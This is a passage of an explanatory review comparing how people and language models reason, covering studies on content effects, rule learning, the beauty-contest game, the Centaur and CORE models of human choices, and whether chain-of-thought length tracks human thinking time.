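Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that these models resemble people because they match patterns, meaning that the whole content of a problem prompts the answer. The models also contained information about structure, but it contributed less to the resemblance. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model and saw the resemblance weaken.

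This evidence has limits, though. Removing content-sensitive heads also hurt the models' accuracy more, so the models may have become less like people partly because they lost parts they needed to answer well at all. The researchers could not inspect DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2 in this way, so the result may not apply to the models that outperformed people. They also could not run this test on people, so they could only infer from people's answers that people match patterns too.

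### Learning a hidden rule

In the experiments so far, people and models had to apply what they already knew. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested whether people and models also form new rules in similar ways. The researchers used an existing experiment in which people see a few shapes at a time and say which ones are "wudsy", an invented word. After each set, people learn the right answers and can revise their guess about what the word means. The rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or a harder one that depends on the other shapes in the set, such as "the same shape as a yellow object".

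Loo and colleagues described the shapes in words and tested ten models, all now old, on 112 rules. In the last quarter of each run, GPT-4 labeled 98.7 percent of shapes correctly for the simpler rules, compared with 93.2 percent for people. For the harder rules, people labeled 79.2 percent correctly, compared with 73.7 percent for GPT-4.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using. For the simpler rules, its labels fit its stated rule 96.3 percent of the time, but its final statement matched the true rule in only 44.1 percent of cases. In one run, every shape was wudsy except circles that weren't blue. GPT-4 settled on "rectangle or triangle", which wrongly excluded blue circles but fit 93 percent of the labels GPT-4 had seen. In the harder cases, GPT-4 never found the true rule.

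Loo and colleagues compared this with a Bayesian model, a program that starts with logical concepts such as "and" and "not" and weighs possible rules against the evidence. Models of this kind had been the best account of how people do the task. The Bayesian model found the true rule in 82.4 percent of the simpler cases. Participants in the original experiment described their rules too vaguely to show which of the two is more like people here, and they may also have been using approximations.

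Another experiment compared how people and models learned over time. The researchers trained Gemma-7B, a small model, on people's answers, then tested it on new lists of shapes. According to The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds*, Gemma-7B accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in people's answers, more than the Bayesian model did. It often matched the points where people's accuracy rose or fell, which suggests that the same examples caused both to make mistakes. But because the model had learned from human answers, this is weaker evidence that models make such mistakes on their own.

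### Guessing what others will guess

Models can also differ from people by reasoning further ahead. The "beauty contest" game tests how far ahead players think about one another's choices. Its name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a contest in which people pick the faces they expect most others to find attractive. In the usual laboratory version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

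Suppose five players choose 50, 40, 33, 22 and 5. The average is 30, so the target is 20, and the player who chose 22 wins.

A player who expects the others to choose at random will expect an average of 50 and choose 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that far will choose 22, and one who thinks a step further will choose about 15. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0. If everyone chooses 0, nobody can do better by changing only their own number, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

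People usually stop well before that. In a 1995 experiment, students chose 36.73 on average. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues gave the same game to five models from 2024 and 2025 in *Strategizing with AI* (2025). They told the models that their opponents were undergraduates with the same skills as them. The models' average choices ranged from 22.24 for GPT-4o mini to 2.80 for Llama 4 Maverick.

The aim of the game is to win by guessing closest to the target, although economists often call lower numbers more rational or sophisticated because they are closer to the equilibrium. Against students who average 36.73, the target is about 24.5, so a guess of 22 is very good and a guess of 3 is further from the target than the students' own average. Llama's typical choice would make sense only if the students were likely to reason almost all the way to 0, but only 6 percent of people in the original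 experiments chose a number below 10.

With two players, choosing 0 can tie but never lose, though most people miss this. Two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so the lower number wins. If the players choose 30 and 60, for example, the average is 45 and the target is 30. In an earlier experiment, only 10 percent of students and 37 percent of people at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0. The models missed the solution too. Alekseenko and colleagues collected 500 answers to two-player games and had GPT-4o classify the explanations, and it found none that correctly explained why 0 was safe.

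Model size made a large difference in the game with a target of two-thirds, where the smallest Llama model tested averaged 53 and the largest 17.66. A version with 3 billion parameters averaged 38.72, close to the students' average. But random guesses would average 50, so a weak model can come close to the human average without reasoning as people do. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports the opposite overall result, that AI players think zero to one step ahead, less far than people did in earlier experiments. Whether models overthink or underthink the game evidently depends on which models play and how researchers set it up. In *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026), Alekseenko and her coauthors describe their findings as evidence of differences between people and AI, not of superiority.

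### Do similar mistakes have the same cause?

Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that the similarities arise because people and models both reason largely by matching patterns. They don't regard this as a defect, because everyday problems are open-ended and details that look irrelevant often turn out to matter, so a reasoner who ignored content would often do worse. Critics sometimes say that models don't really reason because changing a word can change their answer, but Studdiford and Lupyan reply that by this standard people don't really reason either, since their answers also depend on wording.

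The other possibility is that similar mistakes have different causes. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up our errors from it. In The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, Jake Russin, a researcher at Brown University, said this makes it hard to tell whether similarities come from shared principles or learned imitation. His colleague David Badre was more optimistic, and took the experiments on hidden rules to suggest that models rely on computations similar to ours.

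Neuroscience News' *AI LLMs Learn Like Us, But Without Abstract Thought* describes a study in which language models formed new words by analogy with words they knew, much as people do. But the study found that people also group individual uses of a word into an abstract category, which the models did not do.

Lampinen and colleagues describe two ways that content effects could arise in a model. The model could copy the faulty inferences in its training text, or it could learn that believable statements are usually true and come to rely on this, as people may also do from experience. Only the second would mean that the bias arises because it is useful, as it may in people. Copying would still have some parallel in people, since they pick up habits of reasoning from one another.

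I think the evidence supports the first explanation only in part. Some models clearly rely on content much as people do, and the experiment with attention heads makes it unlikely that the resemblance is a coincidence. But that experiment does not rule out copying, because a model could use the same heads to reproduce errors it learned from us. People and models also give different wrong answers on Wason's task, which suggests that their mistakes do not always come from the same process.

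A more direct test would change what models learn from. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text with as many faulty arguments as possible removed and true statements about the world kept. If both models preferred believable conclusions, copying faulty arguments would be a poor explanation. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest training models on an amount of language closer to what a person encounters, to see whether the same biases appear.

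Another test is whether the same help corrects the same mistakes in people and models. People who took longer over Wason's task did better, and writing out steps helped some models, which looks like a parallel. But in the study that used the bat-and-ball problem, people and models responded differently to hints about strategy. People who say that a painting is now south of Ali can often see their mistake once they stop to think. If the same prompt to reconsider corrected mistakes on the painting problem but not the stew problem in both people and models, that would be much harder to explain as coincidence than similar scores would be.

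## If a model predicts people's choices, does it think as they do?

Most of the models in the previous section resembled people even though nobody had trained them on people's answers to such problems. Training a model directly on human choices should produce a closer match. The best-known model trained this way is Centaur, which the NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us* describes as making decisions "in ways that closely resemble those of real people". Centaur predicts choices well, but psychologists disagree about whether this helps to explain how people think.

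### Training on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, began with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset covers 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text. In one experiment, people learned which trees grow best in which garden. Each transcript describes how leafy and branchy each tree is, then records which button the person pressed and how many points they got.

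The researchers then fine-tuned Llama, meaning they trained it further on these transcripts. They kept its original parameters fixed and trained a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. They scored the model only on its predictions of the button presses, so it learned to predict what people did rather than how experimenters word their instructions.

Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood. This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever the person actually chose, so lower is better. Suppose a person chooses between two buttons five times and presses the left one four times. Three models that always give the left button the same probability would score as follows:

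| Probability given to left | Score when the person presses left | Score when the person presses right | Average over five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |

The overconfident model does worse than guessing because of one choice it gave a low probability. The best of the three still scores 0.50, since nobody can fully predict an inconsistent person.

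The researchers trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the other 10 percent. Its average score was 0.44, where lower is better, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur gave people's actual choices a probability of roughly 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the psychologists' models. Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. However, each of those models used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adjust to each person's habits using the earlier part of the transcript.

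Other tests used experiments that were not in the training data. One was a version of the two-step task, a game in which players first choose between two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. There the player chooses between two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Psych-101 included the game with spaceships, and the new version replaced them with magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51, compared with 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a model designed for the task (lower is better). After training on similar games with two options, Centaur also beat Llama and a task-specific model on a game with three. It beat Llama on logic questions based on a law school admission test, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

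In all these tests, Centaur saw what a person had done up to that point, so a bad prediction could not affect the next one. Playing a whole game alone is harder. Suppose a player of the two-step task takes the ship that usually goes to the red planet, but lands on the blue one and finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever worked will take the same ship again, while one who plans ahead will take the other ship because it usually goes to the blue planet. People vary in how much they repeat and how much they plan, and Binz and colleagues found a similar spread when Centaur played by itself. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that in the three tasks it examined, Centaur predicted people's choices accurately but systematically diverged from their behavior when it acted alone.

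Centaur's results do not apply to ordinary chatbots. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants. Centaur's training improved its predictions on this dataset too, including on new tasks. But the training that turns a language model into an assistant made models worse at predicting people, especially in experiments on language and reasoning. The gap was wider in newer models.

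### Superhuman memory and missing instructions

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. Cathleen O'Grady described their tests in the Science article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people commonly manage about seven. It also gave response times of 1 millisecond when prompted to.

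The digits are the better evidence. They show that training on millions of human choices did not give Centaur a limit that affects much of human thought. The response times are harder to interpret. Some transcripts in Psych-101 record how long people took, so Centaur can write a plausible number of milliseconds, but this number does not measure anything inside the model. Writing "1" on request shows that Centaur will describe behavior no person could produce.

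Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur's predictions depended too little on the instructions. They made three altered versions of the text for the four tasks on which it had predicted people best. In one version, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the person saw and did. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. In the third, they deleted everything except the person's choices.

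Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat the last choice. But it did significantly better with the full original text in every comparison, so the instructions did affect its predictions.

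The test that ordered Centaur to answer J is also less damaging than it seems. Centaur was trained to predict a participant's choices, not to act as a participant, and the rest of the transcript showed a person who had never received that order and was playing the original game. Anyone asked to guess that person's next choice would do well to ignore the order too.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the same suspicion more widely. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 percent of their advantage over guessing. When the researchers next replaced the details of what people saw and what happened with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", the models did worse than guessing. On average, then, the models' predictions depended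 on the content of the experiment, and a person's past choices alone were not enough.

The predictions also depended on the order of events where they should. When people picked the odd one out from sets of unrelated objects, shuffling the earlier sets hardly affected the predictions. Shuffling did affect them in a task where each offer of money now or later depended on the person's previous answer.

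Oh and Gobet ran these tests on models trained with the same data as Centaur and a similar method, not on Centaur itself. All fourteen of their trained models beat the best untrained model on the experiments in Psych-101, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. Larger models did better on the new experiments.

### Prediction and explanation

Even if Centaur bases its predictions on the right information, it could use that information in a way that no person does. Bowers compared it to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analog one while working quite differently inside. Centaur comes close to meeting the easiest of the standards for cognitive alignment set out earlier, giving the same answers as people, but this doesn't establish whether it follows the same procedure.

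In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur is a model of behavior without cognition. A serious theory of memory has to rule out some results, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones, or memories becoming easier to recall the longer they go unused. Orr and colleagues think Centaur could be trained to predict such data as readily as real data. They also question what psychologists would learn if its predictions failed, since the fault could lie in the training data, the fine-tuning method or any of 70 billion parameters, none of which corresponds to a claim about the mind.

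Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people playing the two-step task better than Llama's did. Orr and colleagues reply that both the brain and the model must carry information about the task, so a correlation between them need not mean that they process it in the same way.

Another criticism comes from Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. LAPITHS is a framework for judging claims that an AI system is humanlike. It is meant to prevent what they call the ascription fallacy, in which someone sees an AI system match human behavior and concludes that it works as people do. They list four things that they think a humanlike player of the two-step task needs:

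- It adjusts its estimate of each option's value after every reward.
- It plans by combining the chance of reaching each planet with the value of going there.
- It retains information between the first choice and the reward.
- Its memory has a limited capacity.

These critics say that Centaur only retains information. Its parameters do not change during a game, and its memory has no humanlike limit. They also say that it does not plan in the required way, but they infer this from its design. To settle the question, researchers would have to look for the planning calculation in the model's activity.

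Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that Centaur's success on this task was not unusual. They gave five general-purpose models a file about the game, and the models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, not far behind Centaur's 0.51. But the file listed which aliens would give treasure on the current turn, which human players could not know. Without that information, two of the models scored 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 that guessing would score. The experiment therefore does not show that general-purpose models can match Centaur when given only the information people had. The argument about the ascription fallacy does not depend on this experiment.

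### Using a predictor to find theories

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a step toward a theory of the mind, not a finished one. They argue that a good predictor can help researchers find explanations even if the predictor itself is hard to understand. Their case study used an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others.

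The researchers first prompted DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain people's choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as a formal model, this rule fit the data better than the three strategies in the original study. On a measure of misfit that penalizes extra parameters, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, so the choices were more predictable than the rule implied.

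Next, the researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In one, two experts liked product A and three liked product B, but the person chose A, which the most reliable expert had preferred. People apparently gave the most reliable expert extra weight even without a tie. The researchers changed the rule to always combine the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability, and its score improved to 71.7, about as good as Centaur's.

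The final rule is simple enough for a psychologist to understand and test. Centaur showed where the first rule could be improved, which did not require it to reason as people do. But the researchers judged the new rule on the same experiment that had suggested it, so a test on new participants would be more convincing. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) goes further by having AI agents develop theories from experiments in which Centaur stands in for the participants. It reports that such theories can generalize to real people.

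Two of Centaur's creators have since built a model that is meant to be both predictive and understandable. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, describe Centaur as a black box and say that fitting people's choices is necessary but not sufficient for a model of cognition. Their new model, CORE, combines established ideas about learning and memory. It has several layers of memory, and each changes as new text arrives. In simplified form:

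> new memory = (old memory × share retained) + learning rate × (what arrived − what the memory predicted)

CORE therefore stores mainly information it predicted poorly, and old information fades. Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to about 7 million choices from Psych-201. It predicted new sessions better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, with far fewer parameters. If they used the original Centaur, which was trained only on Psych-101, part of this advantage may come from CORE's training data.

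They also had CORE take part in experiments by itself, and it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original studies had found in people. It did worst on language and social judgment, probably because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments. Researchers can remove one part of CORE at a time, which partly answers the question of what psychologists could learn from a failure. With forgetting removed, it reproduced 42 effects, and with only one layer of memory it reproduced 22.

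### What would show a shared process?

Centaur and CORE both predict people well, but Centaur can consult the whole transcript while CORE relies on memories that fade. Unless the two models nonetheless use the same procedure, at least one predicts people's choices without working as people do. Good predictions show that choices follow regular patterns and that a model has captured some of them. Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists can see how much their theories still have to explain.

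Evidence of a shared process would have to come from tests that a good predictor could easily fail, such as tests of memory. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read, partly because they remember too much. They argue for models with humanlike memory. Such a model should forget digits roughly when people do, without having been trained on records of people forgetting them.

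Researchers could also interfere with people and the model in the same way. People plan less in the two-step task when something else occupies their working memory, as Da Pelo and colleagues note. If a model plans by a similar process, restricting its memory should also make it plan less, even if no one in the training data was distracted.

Researchers also need more evidence about how people make these choices. Many participants in Psych-101 saw colors or pictures on a screen, while Centaur read descriptions of them. Orr and colleagues suggest giving people the text version to see whether they behave the same way. They also criticize the Centaur study for leaving out evidence such as eye movements. In the experiment with expert ratings, eye movements could show whether people look at the most reliable expert first and stop there, or read all four ratings before they choose. Researchers could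 then check whether hiding the ratings a person never looked at changes the model's prediction.

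## Do AI systems find the same problems hard and work through them the same way?

The time a person takes to solve a problem can reveal something about how they solve it. For example, people are slower at 47 + 38 than at 42 + 37 because the first sum involves carrying. If an AI system also did more work on the first sum, it would resemble people in a way that couldn't be seen from the answers alone, since people and the system would get both sums right.

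### Seconds and tokens

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, syllogisms and puzzles with colored grids. They recorded how long each person took to answer and how many tokens each model wrote in its chain of thought. They counted tokens instead of timing the models because a model's speed depends more on the computer running it than on the effort a problem demands, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains.

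Problems that took people longer also tended to produce longer chains of thought. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between tokens and human response times averaged 0.57 within a task, which means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in people's times. Across the averages for the seven tasks, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and the grid puzzles took the most. Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research at MIT, found the similarity striking because developers want correct answers and don't care whether a model reaches them the way people do.

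The 0.97 is nevertheless weaker evidence than it looks. It compares only seven averages, and averages hide what happens inside each task. These invented numbers show how far the two can come apart:

| Task | Human seconds on three problems | Model tokens on the same problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 4, 5, 6 | 100, 120, 100 |
| Syllogisms | 15, 20, 25 | 400, 500, 400 |
| Grid puzzles | 80, 100, 120 | 5,000, 6,000, 5,000 |

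Within each task, the correlation is close to zero, so the token counts don't help predict which sum or which puzzle people find hardest. But the three task averages correlate at 0.99 on a logarithmic scale, because sums are quick and grid puzzles are slow for both people and models. Anything else that increases from sums to grid puzzles, such as the amount of material to take in, could produce a similar correlation.

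The real models did better than this within tasks, but not equally well in all of them. Han-yu Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reanalyzed the data on the grid puzzles and found that, across five reasoning models, the correlation between trace length and human response time was only 0.16 to 0.30. The grid puzzles were the most demanding task and greatly widened the range of the comparison between tasks, but the models' trace lengths were a poor guide to which of these puzzles people found hard.

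### What do the tokens measure?

The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which later published three critical letters and a reply to each. Hu and Wang (2026) summarize the exchange in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that the original argument assumed an untested causal link. If tokens are the work that a problem requires, a model that writes fewer should make more mistakes, as people do when rushed. They changed the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which made a negligible difference to its accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about problems as trivial as 2 + 2. They concluded that the length of a chain of thought may reflect a wordy style learned in training.

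*S1-Bench* (Zhang, 2025) found the same wordiness in 28 reasoning models tested on simple questions. How much they wrote about a question did not match how difficult they seemed to judge it.

In a second letter, Y. Hu argued that the text may help a model produce its next words without recording the computation behind the answer. Some evidence supports this doubt about faithfulness. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 paper in which 30 to 60 percent of the steps that open reasoning models wrote for math questions had little effect on their answers. If half the steps barely affect the answer, the number of tokens is at best a rough measure of the work done.

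In the third letter, Dujmović compared birds and cars. Both take longer on longer journeys and may slow down in a headwind, but a bird flaps its wings and a car burns fuel to turn its wheels. Similar journey times are no evidence of a similar mechanism, and Dujmović argued that the same is true of people and models.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is a real regularity that needs explaining, even if the chains of thought are unfaithful. People's accounts of their own thinking can be unreliable too, and their response times are still useful. The researchers located the match at what they called the rational level, which sits above procedure in Marr's scheme and concerns how much effort a problem calls for. They did not claim that people and models follow the same procedure. Their position is more modest than the account in MIT News, which presented the result as one way in which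 reasoning models think like humans.

I think the reply answers Hu's objection better than it answers Dujmović's. Dujmović can accept that the regularity is real and still ask why it should be evidence about thinking. Two very different adding machines would both take longer to add longer numbers, because longer numbers have more digits to add.

### Effort settings and arithmetic

Hu and Wang repeated the effort test with two sizes of GPT-OSS and found that the effort setting made little difference to how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the models wrote about the same amount at high effort as at low effort. Hu and Wang concluded that the setting sets a maximum length and that training largely determines how much a model writes about each problem.

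This weakens the argument from Vankov and colleagues. To find out whether writing less hurts accuracy, researchers need a model that actually writes less.

It also weakens Hu and Wang's main result, that the match with human response times stayed almost the same at all three settings. They take this stability as evidence that the match is not a coincidence. But if the models wrote nearly the same text at each setting, the match could hardly have changed.

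Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more informative. They compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition versus subtraction, sums without carrying versus with it, two numbers versus three, and one-digit versus two-digit numbers. The models wrote more for the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. However, these were really 16 comparisons, each repeated at three nearly identical settings. Some of the differences also have a simpler explanation, since a problem with three numbers takes more tokens just to copy out.

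Carrying is a better test because 47 + 38, which requires it, is the same length as 42 + 37, which does not. A general habit of wordiness would not explain why a model writes more about one than the other. Carrying reliably slowed people down when problems were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. The larger model showed a similar pattern, while the smaller one matched it less well.

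The match can also fail on simple mathematics. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens when asked to square a number than when asked to add numbers and then square the result. It was also less accurate on the two-step task, so its shorter chain of thought there did not indicate that the task was easier for it.

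The comparison also depends on which kind of difficulty a test varies. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee (2025) looked for the reasoning length that gave models the best chance of a correct answer. This length increased with the number of steps a model had to keep track of, but not with the number of possible states. A study that made problems harder only by adding steps could therefore find a close match between models and people, but miss a difference that would appear if it added possible states.

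### Copying a teacher's reasoning

Distillation provides another test of the wordiness explanation. Developers train one model, the student, on chains of thought written by another, the teacher. If a reasoning style were enough to produce the match with people, a student that learned the style should also show the match.

According to Hu and Wang, Y. Hu and colleagues found that the teacher models' match with human response times mostly did not carry over to the student models. The teachers were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and their average correlation with human response times was 0.64. The students still wrote long chains of thought, but their correlation was only 0.34.

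This is good evidence that long, humanlike text does not by itself produce a humanlike pattern of effort. It is weaker evidence for Hu and Wang's conclusion that reinforcement learning produces the pattern. Student models are often smaller and less capable than their teachers, and when a model has trouble solving a problem, the length of its response may have nothing to do with how hard people find that problem.

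In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which is not one but can write out steps when asked. R1's correlation with human response times was 0.33 and V3's was 0.20, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Choosing the better explanation

Arthur studied abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for an observation. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance. The second is better.

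A model might learn that certain kinds of syllogism are hard and write more whenever it sees one, without doing any more reasoning. Arthur chose problems like the one about Alec's phone to rule out this shortcut, because their form gives little clue to their difficulty.

Arthur gave 160 of these problems to 120 people, each of whom answered 40. People took longer on longer problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between length and response time. Reading time could easily create an apparent match in thinking effort between people and models, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing them. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B.

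A single chain of thought can be unusually long or short by chance. When Arthur ran each problem 25 times through GPT-OSS-20B, with some randomness in its choice of words, and averaged the lengths, the correlation with the human times rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The human times were already averages over about 30 people per problem, so part of the earlier gap probably came from random variation in the length of the model's chains of thought.

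People and models also had trouble with the same problems. People were right 82.5 percent of the time on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, but only 47.8 percent of the time on those it missed. Arthur takes these shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning, since a model that had memorized the answers should have got nearly all the problems right.

But there were only two options, so people did about as well as chance on the problems that R1 missed. Some of those problems may be ambiguous, like the one about the stew in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, or have a questionable official answer.

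### Giving up and carrying on

Even if the same problems are hard for people and models, they may respond differently to the difficulty. Someone stuck on a puzzle can keep trying, change approach or give up. Comparing average times across problems cannot distinguish these responses, so Han-yu Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26 percent longer than their successful ones. The estimates showed the same pattern for short stories that called for intuitive judgments about physical or social situations, although the difference for people was small enough to be due to chance.

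Some people who failed evidently stopped early, while others worked hard and still got the answer wrong. People answered each grid puzzle by filling in a grid, so the number of changes they made shows how much they tried. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. Part of the extra time on successful attempts came from filling in the grid. When Han-yu Wang took the number of changes into account, the time difference between successful and failed attempts shrank by about half.

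The reversal did not clearly extend to a third task, which asked about relations between things. When Han-yu Wang analyzed people and models separately, both spent longer on attempts that succeeded. A joint analysis of the problems they shared still found a difference between people and models, but this result is fragile because each model had made only five to eight errors. On the grid puzzles, by contrast, the four models with the most data got roughly 80 to 95 percent of their scored answers wrong, and models that usually succeed might behave differently.

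Han-yu Wang explains the difference with a rule from research on how to use limited time and effort:

> value of another step = expected improvement in the answer − cost of the step

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points, and another minute would raise the chance of finding it from 40 to 45 percent. The extra minute adds 0.5 points on average, so it makes sense to continue if the penalty for using it is 0.3 points, but not if it is 0.8.

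Evidence suggests that people follow something like this rule. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analyzed over 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where further thought was more useful. The relationship was stronger among better players.

A model may continue for longer than a person because it estimates a greater benefit from the next step, or because its training penalized extra text little or even rewarded it. The recorded attempts cannot distinguish these explanations. Han-yu Wang proposes giving the same model randomly chosen token limits on the same problem and asking it for an answer when it reaches each limit. If accuracy rises with the limit, the extra text is useful on average, even though many long attempts fail. If accuracy levels off while the text keeps growing,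 much of the extra text is wasted. This is also the test Vankov and colleagues needed, because it directly changes how much the model writes.

### The steps people and models use

Length is a crude description of a chain of thought, because a person and a model could spend the same effort on a problem while one draws up a plan and the other tries one idea after another. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 typically sets a goal, breaks the problem into parts, and then repeatedly reconsiders or checks its work.

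Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared such patterns with human ones on a large scale. They listed 28 elements of reasoning, drawn from research in cognitive science. In one of their examples, a child building a LEGO spaceship might divide it into body, wings and cockpit (decomposition), check that the pieces hold together (verification), or go back to an earlier step when a wing falls off (backtracking). Other elements concern control over one's own thinking, such as choosing a strategy or recognizing what one doesn't know.

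The researchers looked for these elements in about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models. They also collected 1,346 traces from people who thought aloud while working on 30 problems that the models also solved.

The models used nearly every element of reasoning that people did, but differed mainly in when and how they used them. Models most often began building a solution before working out what the problem involved. In both groups, successful attempts tended to start with identifying the important features and constraints. This was people's most common starting point on some kinds of problem, such as diagnosing a fault and finding a remedy.

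People and models also failed differently. When people went wrong, their reasoning tended to become incoherent, and they commented more on what they did or did not know. The models' reasoning usually stayed highly coherent even when their answers were wrong. Coherence in a model's chain of thought is therefore a weaker reason to trust its answer than coherence in a person's reasoning.

Failed model traces do have some warning signs, though. Han-yu Wang found that on the grid puzzles, failed traces contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length. On the relations task, they contained more repetition. A trace can contain many hesitation words and still be coherent from one sentence to the next, so this does not necessarily contradict Li and colleagues.

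Transcripts of people thinking aloud are hard to compare with a model's chain of thought. People leave a lot unsaid, and a model may write "let me check that" because the phrase is common in its training text. Researchers must also judge whether a sentence shows self-awareness or is just a figure of speech.

Li and colleagues also changed how models approached a problem. For a dilemma, they told the model to identify the conflicting positions, come up with possible resolutions, and then work out where each would lead, which was the order they had found in successful traces. The strongest models improved by 18.8 percentage points on dilemmas and 9.7 points on loosely defined problems in general, while weaker models got worse. The strongest models could evidently carry out the steps but did not reliably choose them without help, which supports the idea that the difference lies partly in control.

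### Gathering evidence and using it

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026), by Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, uses a game with four buttons to separate two parts of reasoning that most tests combine. One button turns up red 90 percent of the time, and the other three do so half the time. Players press buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, without knowing when the game will end, and up to three buttons are unavailable in any round. Players then say which button they think is biased toward red.

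Players need to choose informative buttons and then draw the right conclusion from the results. Each button starts with a 25 percent chance of being the biased one. If a player presses A and gets red, its chance rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 37.5 percent. A second red raises it to about 52 percent. But if the third press is green, it falls to about 18 percent, below that of each untried button, because the biased button rarely turns up green. A player who picks the button with the most reds would wrongly choose A.

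Guiomar and colleagues scored the two skills separately by calculating how often each player would have won by drawing the best possible conclusion from the same evidence. Suppose a player wins 60 percent of games but could have won 68 percent with better conclusions, while a nearly ideal player would win 75 percent. The player loses 8 percentage points to poor conclusions and another 7 to poor choices of evidence.

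People won about 61 percent of their games, and so did GPT-5 mini, the best of the models. All of the models are now old. Longer chains of thought mainly helped models draw better conclusions and did much less to improve their choice of buttons. Some reasoning models matched or surpassed people at drawing conclusions. The best models came close to the lower three-quarters of human players at gathering evidence, but the top quarter were still clearly better.

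Some of this gap may come from differences in how people and models played the game. People used a screen that prevented them from choosing unavailable buttons, while models played through text and sometimes chose buttons they could not press. Models made these mistakes more often while gathering evidence than in their final answers. Reasoning reduced the mistakes, so even the modest improvement in gathering evidence may partly come from following the rules better.

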